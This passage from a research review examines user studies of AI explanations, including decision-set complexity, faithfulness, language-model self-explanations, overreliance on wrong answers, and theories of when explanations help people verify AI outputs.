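Lage and colleagues wrote only one decision set for each condition: six for size, six for concepts and four for repetition. They used each set once per task, with the words shuffled, and gave the recipe and medicine versions identical logical structures. If the ten-line set was confusing for some reason other than its length, it would have slowed people down in both versions and probably in all three tasks.

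The medical version therefore tested new people, new words and higher stakes, but not new sets of rules. The single-stimulus problem thus recurs within each condition. The experiment on repetition was the most vulnerable to it, because it used only one decision set for each number of repetitions.

The 2018 study is a better check because it used different numbers of lines and concepts, so at least some of its decision sets must have been different. Every effect on time had the same direction in both studies, but the sizes differed. In 2018, going from two lines to ten would have added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as going from one concept to five (18 to 34 seconds). In 2019, the extra lines would have added only 8 or 9 seconds, compared with 24 for the extra concepts. Only the 2019 study therefore clearly supports the conclusion that new concepts matter more than length. It is hard to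 say why the results differed, because the tasks and the screening of participants had also changed.

The two studies' results on repetition conflict less than their significance tests suggest. The 2019 p-values imply 95% intervals of about −1.3 to 5.1 seconds per repetition for the medicines and −1.5 to 3.2 for the recipes. Both include the 2018 effects of 2.1 and 2.4 seconds, so the 2019 result does not show that repetition adds no time.

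In the medical version of the 2018 study, however, people were significantly less accurate with longer decision sets and significantly more accurate with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more carefully.

Lines and concepts are also harder to compare than they seem. The questions required people to use every concept to reach the answer, but people could presumably skim a line whose conditions did not apply to the alien. If most of the concepts in an explanation had been irrelevant to the case, each one might have added less than 6 seconds.

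The evidence that the effects were the same for all three tasks is weaker than the evidence that they were the same for the two versions. Lage and colleagues based their conclusion about the tasks on trends in their graphs. Their regressions measured how much longer one task took than another, but did not test whether the effect of an extra line or concept differed between tasks.

Finally, the results exclude most recruits. Participants had two attempts to answer a set of three practice questions correctly, and 59% of the 2019 recruits were excluded for failing to do so or, in six cases, for taking more than five minutes over a question. Lage and colleagues defend this rule because decision sets are meant for trained experts, whom they could not train in a short online study. That is reasonable if the results are about people who are comfortable with logic. But the excluded recruits are also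 the most likely to make mistakes when an explanation gets longer, so we can learn little from the experiments about explanations for the general public.

### Explanations that cannot be wrong

The decision set was the complete logic of the imaginary system, so it could not misrepresent it. Lage and colleagues call the decision sets "models" in their conference paper and "explanations" in a longer version, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), and both words fit equally well.

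An explanation of a neural network is usually an approximation, and researchers call it *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the network does. A shorter explanation often has to leave out something that affected the output. A longer explanation can therefore be more faithful, but the alien experiments could measure only the drawbacks of length.

Suppose a bank's model uses thirty facts about each applicant, and gender has a small effect on its decisions. A list of the three most important facts may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it will mislead an employee checking whether the model used gender, because the list leaves gender out.

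Nofshin and colleagues tested this trade-off with feature attributions. Their participants also dealt with aliens, but here the researchers wrote mathematical functions to stand in for the AI and computed several explanations of each function. Some explanations were as faithful as possible, some were *sparse* (many features scored zero), some were *robust* (similar cases got similar explanations), and some were both sparse and robust.

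When participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis, the most faithful explanations worked better than all the others, including the sparse ones. In a counterfactual task, robust explanations worked better than sparse ones. In forward simulation under time pressure, sparse explanations worked better than the most faithful ones, but only among the better-performing half of participants. Leaving out details therefore made people do worse in one task and may have helped some of them in another.

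The groups in this study were very small, with a median of 10 people, because only 156 of the 287 recruits passed the comprehension checks. The researchers had used a computer simulation to predict 17 differences between explanations. Seven appeared among all participants, and 13 appeared among the higher-scoring half. The 13 is probably too high, because dropping low scorers also removes much of the variation that makes differences hard to detect.

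There are other reasons to doubt that simpler is always better. Lage and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people sometimes understood larger models better. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, question the conventional wisdom that simpler rules are more interpretable, and focus on how plausible people find them. Plausibility could hardly matter in the alien experiments, because the researchers chose a subject nobody had expectations about, whereas a doctor reading rules about human patients will have many expectations.

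### The same properties in other explanations

Later studies have varied the length or detail of quite different explanations, and in most of them more detail had some drawback for the people using them. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), which concerns a model that turns questions into database queries, people spent the most time on the most detailed explanations. But they spent about as long on low-detail explanations as on medium-detail ones, so time did not rise steadily with detail.

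*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study of explanations for meeting schedules. When one explanation cited two people's preferences and another cited three, 64.1% of participants found the shorter one easier to understand. The majority was larger when the longer explanation cited four. Participants gave opinions about two explanations side by side and didn't have to use either for a task.

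For image classifiers, some techniques explain an output by listing the visual concepts the network detected. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation, according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). They proposed a strict limit of 32. But the concepts in these lists are presumably familiar to the reader, whereas those in the alien experiments were newly defined, so the two findings have less in common than the shared word "concept" suggests.

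Researchers have also applied cognitive chunks to charts. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes a method called COGAM that counts the visual chunks in an explanation and adjusts its complexity to balance accuracy against mental effort. Designers can count chunks in a chart as well as in a list of rules, but they would need separate evidence that a chunk takes the same mental effort in both.

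Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a closer test with real models in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained one neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They approximated each network with either a decision tree or a list of weights. Each type had a small and a large version, with two or three levels of questions in the tree and three or six weights in the list. The 340 participants tried to predict the network's outputs, and then to change them by editing one attribute.

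Explanation size had no significant effect on accuracy in either task. This agrees with the 2019 alien study and extends its finding to weights and real networks. But Rawshan and colleagues selected the cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, which meant larger explanations could not be more faithful than smaller ones. The range of sizes was also narrower than in the apartment experiments, where size did matter.

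The combination of data and explanation did matter. On the mushroom data, people who could see rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see weights. On the wine data, when the explanation was hidden, people who had learned from weights did better than those who had learned from rules (72.3% against 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues think rules suited the mushrooms partly because the effects of their attributes were less linear. If so, the best explanation depends on the pattern the model has learned, and a study with an imaginary model cannot take that into account.

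Keeping the explanation on the screen also helped people with rules, who did much better on the mushroom task when they could see the rules than when they had to remember them (78.7% against 63.9%). It made no significant difference for people with weights.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, always removed the explanation before the test. Participants studied two examples of a flower, mushroom or cactus with explanations, then classified six new ones. Software derived the explanations from hand-written logical rules. For some participants, the researchers grouped details that led to the same result, for example replacing "water" with "water or mud". For others, they removed details that were the same in every case, or did both.

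People who saw explanations with grouped details classified more plants correctly than people who saw the full explanation. So did people who saw explanations with details both grouped and removed, and they also answered faster. So the form of an explanation can affect accuracy, at least when people have to remember it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the study had only 99 participants in four unequal groups and the overall difference in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049).

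The groups in these explanations had no names, which fits the finding that people did better when the aliens' concepts were unnamed. But Saribatur and colleagues did not test named groups, so their experiment can't confirm that finding.

### What designers can use

Both Narayanan and colleagues and Lage and colleagues anticipated the objection that their explanations were artificial. They replied that designers can use the experiments to decide what to optimise. An algorithm that learns a decision set can include a *regulariser*, a penalty that makes it prefer simpler rules, and designers have to choose which kind of complexity to penalise. Some had penalised overlap between rules, which is a form of repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest focusing instead on length and on how the rules introduce new concepts.

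This is a good defence of the method, because a designer choosing what to penalise needs only a rough ranking, not exact times in seconds. It is a less convincing defence of this particular ranking, because the relative importance of lines and concepts changed between 2018 and 2019. The advice is also limited to decision sets. Lage and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for other kinds of model, and claim only that common design principles may exist.

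Some evidence counts against a single ranking for all purposes. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes an algorithm that chooses between models by testing them on people instead of using a fixed measure of simplicity. The measure best supported by the results tended to differ between datasets.

A designer could still use the alien experiments to decide what to try first. If an explanation defines five new terms, for instance, it makes sense to test a version without them before trying to reduce repeated words. With a real model, though, the designer would also have to check whether the simpler version leaves out something users need for their task.

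## Do findings about earlier techniques hold for explanations written by language models?

In the alien experiments, the researchers could change the number of rules while keeping everything else constant because they wrote every word themselves. Many people now get explanations from chatbots, which write the answer and the explanation together, and researchers have much less control over what they write.

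A *self-explanation* is a text in which a language model explains its own answer. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call the text a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, and it can influence the answer. An explanation written after the answer is *post-hoc* and cannot influence that answer.

### What changes when the model writes the text

An explanation written by a language model doesn't necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through reasoning that need not make sense to a reader. A saliency map can also be unfaithful, but it is at least calculated from the network by a fixed procedure. Readers may not know the difference. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering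 Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

A model can also word its answer to the same question differently each time. ChatGPT's responses to Kim and colleagues' questions ranged from 48 to 213 words, so they asked it for a single paragraph of at most 180 words. This made the comparison fairer but the text less typical of what users see. Researchers can show the same feature scores as a chart or as sentences, but they can't make a paragraph less fluent without rewriting it, which may change its content.

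Finally, newer models have replaced most of those in the experiments below, and the interfaces have changed too. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

### Predicting a model from its own words

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether self-explanations help people with counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In one example, the model answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question asked whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they were altered to the standard size, shape and weight.

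The study covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Hong and Roth produced seven sets of follow-up questions. Each model wrote one set. The other four came from changing the original question by reversing an assumption (as with the Oscars), replacing a key term with a related one, swapping a word such as "all" for "some", or adding a relevant fact.

Twenty-eight student volunteers made predictions about GPT-4 only, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each phase, the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions and could easily be due to chance. The second phase repeated the same questions, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

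The results depended on the kind of follow-up question. Explanations raised accuracy most on questions with an added fact, by six percentage points, and lowered it by two points on questions GPT-3.5 wrote. When the question reversed an assumption, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Hong and Roth also had two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, make the same predictions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, far more than they raised people's. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. GPT-4's chains of thought raised GPT-4.1's average accuracy from 54% to 70%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often (81% of the time instead of 64%). When it did guess, it was right 84% of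 the time without explanations and 86% with them, a gain about as small as people's.

The judges did about equally well with chains of thought and post-hoc justifications. Results depended much more on the type of follow-up question than on the model. With chains of thought, the stronger judge's average gain was between 13 and 16 points for each of the three models, but across question types it ranged from 1 point for questions with an added fact to 20 for questions that swapped "all" for "some". Similarly, results in the saliency experiments by Colin and colleagues varied much more between sets of images than between algorithms.

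### Agreement between models

Pal and colleagues found that sharing one model's reasoning made other models agree more on medical calculations. They used five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On a second set of problems, in which the models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

Models can agree more often without becoming more accurate. After the researchers trained a small model further on the medical calculations, its reasoning led other models to agree 39% of the time instead of 11%, but their accuracy stayed about the same (30% before and 29% after). In another test, one model solved 43% of the calculations with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

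Agreement between models is also not the same as human understanding. The study found a link between agreement and human ratings, but based it on only four setups, all built from the same three models. Two setups used a single model. In the other two, a pair of models proposed each sentence and the third picked the least surprising proposal. With four data points, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant.

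Pal and colleagues also warn that different models may share a bias towards a particular explanation. If so, the models could all follow an explanation that a person would find confusing or reject.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Three experiments measured how often people accept a language model's answer with and without an explanation.

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations in advance, asking it to justify the right answer to each question and, separately, the wrong one. The explanations therefore can't describe how ChatGPT would have reached an answer, although participants read them much as they would read any chatbot's response.

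Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most participants. Half of the answers were again wrong. DeepSeek R1 wrote the chains of thought, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc justifications of the same answers.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the evidence the AI had used.

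| Experiment | Explanation | Right answers accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Justification, no sources | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Justification | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |
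| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |

In all three experiments, people accepted wrong answers more often, by four or five points, when they saw a text that argued only for the AI's answer. The evidence is weaker than three similar results would suggest. Kim and colleagues found a significant effect of explanations on agreement with the AI, but Warren and colleagues did not. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between groups is about seven points. That is larger than the rise they found with justifications and about as large as the fall they found with arguments for and against.

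In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read reasoning traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the solution, and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can check the evidence. In their study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked on a source. The suggestion is plausible, but everyone in Warren and colleagues' study had the evidence, so it could not test whether access to the evidence prevented overreliance. Its sample was also too small to detect small effects.

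Kim and colleagues did vary whether answers came with links to sources. Adding links to answers that had no explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. All the links led to real, relevant pages, though. Chatbots sometimes invent references, which might make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Gaps, contradictions, tone and length

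Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied flaws in the text of explanations. Each of 800 people read one moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, along with reasoning written by GPT-4V. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or introduced one kind of flaw, then asked participants whether it contained an error.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) |
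|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Unlike the studies of witnesses, where one unusual child could have determined the result, the experiment by Park and colleagues used 400 scenarios. It also supports a weaker finding by Kim and colleagues, whose participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of Kim and colleagues' explanations contained contradictions, all accidental, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Park and colleagues inserted the contradictions themselves and found that people agreed less with the judgement when the explanation contained one.

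They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors 47.0% of the time with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, these averages appear to include the intact reasoning, because the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report errors whether or not the reasoning contained any.

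Showing a model's uncertainty has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which marking uncertain words reduced reliance on wrong answers, but often slowed people down and did not consistently make their reliance more appropriate.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary reasoning about mathematical word problems with a much longer version whose steps readers could check one by one. People found the longer version more useful and easier to use. They did not trust it significantly more, judge the answers more accurately or correct more mistakes. The longer text also had different content, so its length may not explain either result.

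### What recurs and what does not

Several of these results resemble findings about older techniques. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations from earlier systems made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues' experiment with photographs of similar birds showed a comparable tendency. But heatmaps helped the factory workers overrule the AI's mistakes.

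Ratings of language models' explanations are no better a guide to performance than ratings of earlier techniques were. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated 83% of the post-hoc justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them. They rated only 56.5% of the chains of thought helpful in this way, but their judgements were slightly more accurate with them (60.4% against 58.3%). People who don't notice a missing step have much the same problem as the bank employee whose list of three important facts leaves out gender.

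The findings on length are harder to reconcile. People took more time with longer sets of rules and found them more difficult, but readers found longer reasoning about mathematical problems easier. This may be because readers had to search the rules for the lines that applied but could read the mathematical steps in order. Nobody tested this explanation, and the extra rules served a different purpose from the extra sentences in the mathematical reasoning.

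Bar charts have no close equivalent to the tone, cited sources and contradictions in written explanations, so the older studies offer little guidance on them. The closest evidence is probably Nourani and colleagues' finding that meaningless explanations made people underestimate an image classifier. This suggests that visible flaws reduce trust in both kinds of explanation.

The studies in these comparisons also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. No experiment described here gave people the same answers with a feature attribution in one condition and a language model's text in another. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people judged the credibility of news posts more accurately with text than with graphical explanations, but the difference in accuracy could be due to the format.

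### One model at a time

In most of these experiments, each kind of explanation came from a single model. GPT-4 wrote all the explanations that people saw in Hong and Roth's study, and GPT-4V wrote all the reasoning in Park and colleagues' study. When Palod and colleagues compared chains of thought with justifications, they also compared two different models, so either difference could explain the result.

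The fact-checking experiment is typical. Warren and colleagues used explanations from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that researchers can run on their own computers, and edited them to have the same structure and similar lengths. As in a study of one saliency map, the margins of error do not account for how people's responses might differ with another model's explanations. The experiment also appears in a co-author's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which reports the same evidence rather than a replication.

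Researchers can avoid depending on one model by testing explanations from several. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested explanations of how much one member of an online network trusts another. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote explanations for the same 12 questions. Each question appeared with a different model's explanation in each of three questionnaires, so no single model could determine the average result. If the standard deviation of effects across models were 0.3, using three models instead of one would reduce the contribution of this variation to the standard error from 0.30 to 0.17. But the study had only 20 volunteers and reported averages over all three models, which don't show how much the models differed.

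Even a study of every current model would leave out next year's, which may be more accurate as well as more fluent. Accuracy matters because the harm from persuasive explanations depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured when the AI gave no sources, explanations would raise the share of questions people got right whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, explanations would raise this share from 65% to 75%. But Kim and colleagues measured those acceptance rates with an AI that was wrong half the time, and people may learn to check a more accurate one less.

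## Can theory carry a finding to techniques that were not tested?

New language models appear faster than researchers can test their explanations on people. But researchers who knew why explanations help or fail could predict a new explanation's effect without a user study. The earlier formula used a property such as length to account for part of the difference between techniques. A theory would replace length with something closer to the cause, such as how much time an explanation saves a person who wants to check the AI's answer. The time saved depends on the task and the user as well as the technique, so the same technique could have a large effect in one job and none in another.

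### When is it worth checking the AI?

People often accept an AI's wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is partly a choice. Checking an answer takes effort and accepting it takes almost none, so people check only when it seems worthwhile. The researchers do not write this as an equation, but its simplest form would be:

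check if (chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer) > cost of checking

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check. If the task is already easy, or if reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves little effort and should make little difference to overreliance.

The researchers tested this theory with mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Participants had to decide which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was the AI's path to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

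| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or no explanation | Less overreliance with the path in large mazes, no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | Less overreliance with highlighting in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made a mistake | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
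| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less overreliance with 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the reward people would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighting than for words |

Study 2 is the most useful for generalising. The highlighted and written paths contained the same information, but overreliance was no lower with the written ones than with no explanation. Unlike a theory about which techniques are good, a theory about the effort of checking predicts this, because readers have to trace the words through the maze.

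The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by 1.74 in large mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and by 0.16 in small ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The interval for small mazes includes 1.74, so the path might have helped just as much there. The researchers had kept only small mazes that everyone in a pretest solved alone, which probably left little overreliance to reduce. The result with the blue path comes from only 15 people.

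Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their theory to explain earlier failures. For example, guessing the calories in a photograph of food may take about as much effort as guessing the calories of each ingredient the AI lists and adding them up. This is plausible, but nobody had measured the effort either task takes. If researchers can decide afterwards that a task was too easy or an explanation too hard to read, the theory can explain any failure. To test it on a new technique, they would need to time people both doing the task alone and checking an answer with the explanation. If an explanation saved a lot of time but people accepted as many wrong answers as before, that would count against the theory.

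The mazes were also an easier test of the theory than many real explanations would be, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A list of feature scores may look equally reasonable whether the AI is right or wrong.

### Do higher stakes make people check?

The theory predicts that people will check more when a right answer is worth more. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, a reliable check is worth 10 cents per maze if the bonus is 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents if the bonus is 1 cent. Evidence for this from other tasks is mixed.

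Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI but no explanations. Some participants read that the disease was life-threatening and could earn a bonus of £4.50 instead of £1.50. They took longer to decide than the others but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. This contradicts the prediction, but perhaps only weakly. Both groups rated the diagnoses as about equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt higher, and without explanations participants had no easy way to check the AI's advice.

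Bonuses can also reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgement. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a fixed bonus reduced average reliance on the AI from 0.505 to 0.130, but reliance also fell where the AI was better than people, from 0.734 to 0.297. Some participants said they solved tasks themselves to earn the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. A fall in overreliance, which the maze study looked for, therefore does not prove better checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides some evidence of a real benefit. When money was at stake, people with access to AI advice asked for it less often and gave more correct answers.

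### Can the explanation settle the question?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a stricter condition. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone, but only to the extent that it lets the person *verify* the AI's answer, meaning work out whether it is correct. For a single decision, they consider it much less important whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

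This makes the task more important than the technique. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have ended by calling the film terrible. No explanation can let the reader verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that have yet to happen.

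Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether they thought the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where they thought it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the team also did better than either alone without explanations. The type of explanation cannot fully account for this pattern, because written reasons appear among both the successes and the failures. However, Fok and Weld presumably knew each study's result when they made these judgments.

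Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction about finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. They expect that highlighting the path to the AI's chosen exit will not help much, because another exit might be closer, but that highlighting the shortest path to each exit will. If the single path helped just as much, something other than verification would explain the benefit. This is a good test because it specifies in advance which explanation allows verification. Otherwise the theory risks being circular, since researchers may rely on the user study itself to find out whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

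The two theories usually make similar predictions about a new technique. For example, a new algorithm might produce counterfactuals for loan decisions. These may be useful to an applicant, but they don't help a loan officer check whether the applicant would repay. Both theories therefore predict little benefit for the officer, whichever algorithm produces the counterfactuals. They also fit the earlier finding that heatmaps helped factory workers spot defects.

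The theories differ when an explanation saves effort without settling whether the AI is right, as when a heatmap directs a radiologist to a shadow that is hard to interpret. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect the saved effort to help somewhat, but Fok and Weld would expect little benefit unless the radiologist could then tell whether the AI was right. Only Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit theory predicts that an explanation will fail when a right answer matters too little for people to bother checking the AI's.

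### A test on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas on explanations much less tidy than a path through a maze. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60.5% of these, and people working alone were right about 67.3%.

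Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only one group did significantly better than people working alone (p = 0.023), scoring 73.3%. That group saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict. One such result in nine comparisons could be due to chance, but a follow-up with more people also favoured this version.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
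|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

This supports the verification theory, since a quotation from a website gives people something to check the sentence against. But another group saw the same quotations together with the AI's reasoning and verdicts. They had at least as much to check against and did even better when the AI was right (86%), but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than unaided people. Helping people verify an answer is therefore not enough if the same screen also gives them a reason to accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it seem more authoritative.

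In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, written explanations sometimes took the place of checking the evidence. Participants without one opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

Jain and colleagues also offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did motivate people without AI help, raising their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were misled by its mistakes. This result is the strongest evidence here against a simple trade-off between stakes and effort, although a bonus for reaching a threshold rewards each check less directly than paying 50 cents per maze.

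The quotations stopped helping when the researchers repeated the experiment with more practised workers. Both theories are compatible with this, because help with checking is less useful to people who can already do the task. But a prediction for a new technique then has to specify how skilled its users are.

Making checking easier also seems to help people judge the reasoning of language models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged 85.6% of answers when they saw the reasoning as an interactive graph and 73.5% when it was ordinary text. However, their task was to check the reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether people given the graph would choose to check when they could simply accept an answer.

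### What could an ideal user learn?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) estimates from data how much an explanation could help, which neither theory measures. The estimate is made partly before anyone has used the explanation. It is based on an ideal user who knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information and always makes the best decision. The ideal user's score is an upper limit, because no real person with the same information can do better on average.

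Suppose loan officers predict whether applicants will repay, and score a point for each correct prediction. They have seen the applications and a model's predictions. A new chart then marks some applicants' debts as the main influence on the model's prediction. Here are invented results for 100 applicants:

| Officer's prediction without the chart | Does the chart mark debt? | Repaid | Defaulted |
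|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | No | 40 | 8 |
| Will repay | Yes | 8 | 12 |
| Will default | No | 5 | 7 |
| Will default | Yes | 7 | 13 |

Someone who knew only that 60 in 100 applicants repay would do best to predict repayment every time, and would be right 60 times in 100. Suppose someone who made ideal use of the full applications would be right 80 times. Guo and colleagues call this 20-point difference the *theoretic value of explanation*. It is the same for every technique because it depends only on the decision and the information in the applications.

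An ideal user who saw only the chart would predict default whenever it marked debt, and would be right 70 times (45 repayments and 25 defaults). The chart alone is worth 10 points. But the officers are right 68 times without it. The best way to combine their predictions with the chart is to overrule an officer who expects repayment when the chart marks debt. This gives 72 right answers, so the chart contains only 4 points' worth of information that the officers were not using.

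Finally, the researchers would run an experiment. If officers with the chart were right 69 times and officers without it 68 times, the chart's *behavioural value* would be 1 point.

| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Most that anyone could gain from the applications | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Information in the chart alone | 70 − 60 | 10 |
| Most that the officers could still gain | 80 − 68 | 12 |
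| Information in the chart that the officers were not using | 72 − 68 | 4 |
| What the officers actually gained | 69 − 68 | 1 |

The other 8 points that the officers could gain (80 − 72) depend on information that is in the applications but not in the chart. The chart might still help by prompting officers to read the right part of the form.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal user who already has the application and the model's prediction gains nothing from the chart, because the software calculates the chart from these two things. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is therefore assuming that people miss something in the information they already have. The proof does not cover explanations that bring in outside material, such as the web pages in the fact-checking experiment.

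Researchers can make these calculations for techniques that no user has seen. Guo and colleagues compared four techniques for the decision whether to order a biopsy after a chest X-ray. Two were feature attributions, and the other two showed different kinds of similar case. The similar cases held more information on their own, but none of the four techniques added much to the doctors' decisions. The team inferred those decisions from written reports.

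### Fake hotel reviews and real opinions

Guo and colleagues then applied their method to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in people's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +10 points (7 to 13) |
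| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Opinions of books | Four kinds | Between 0 and +1 |
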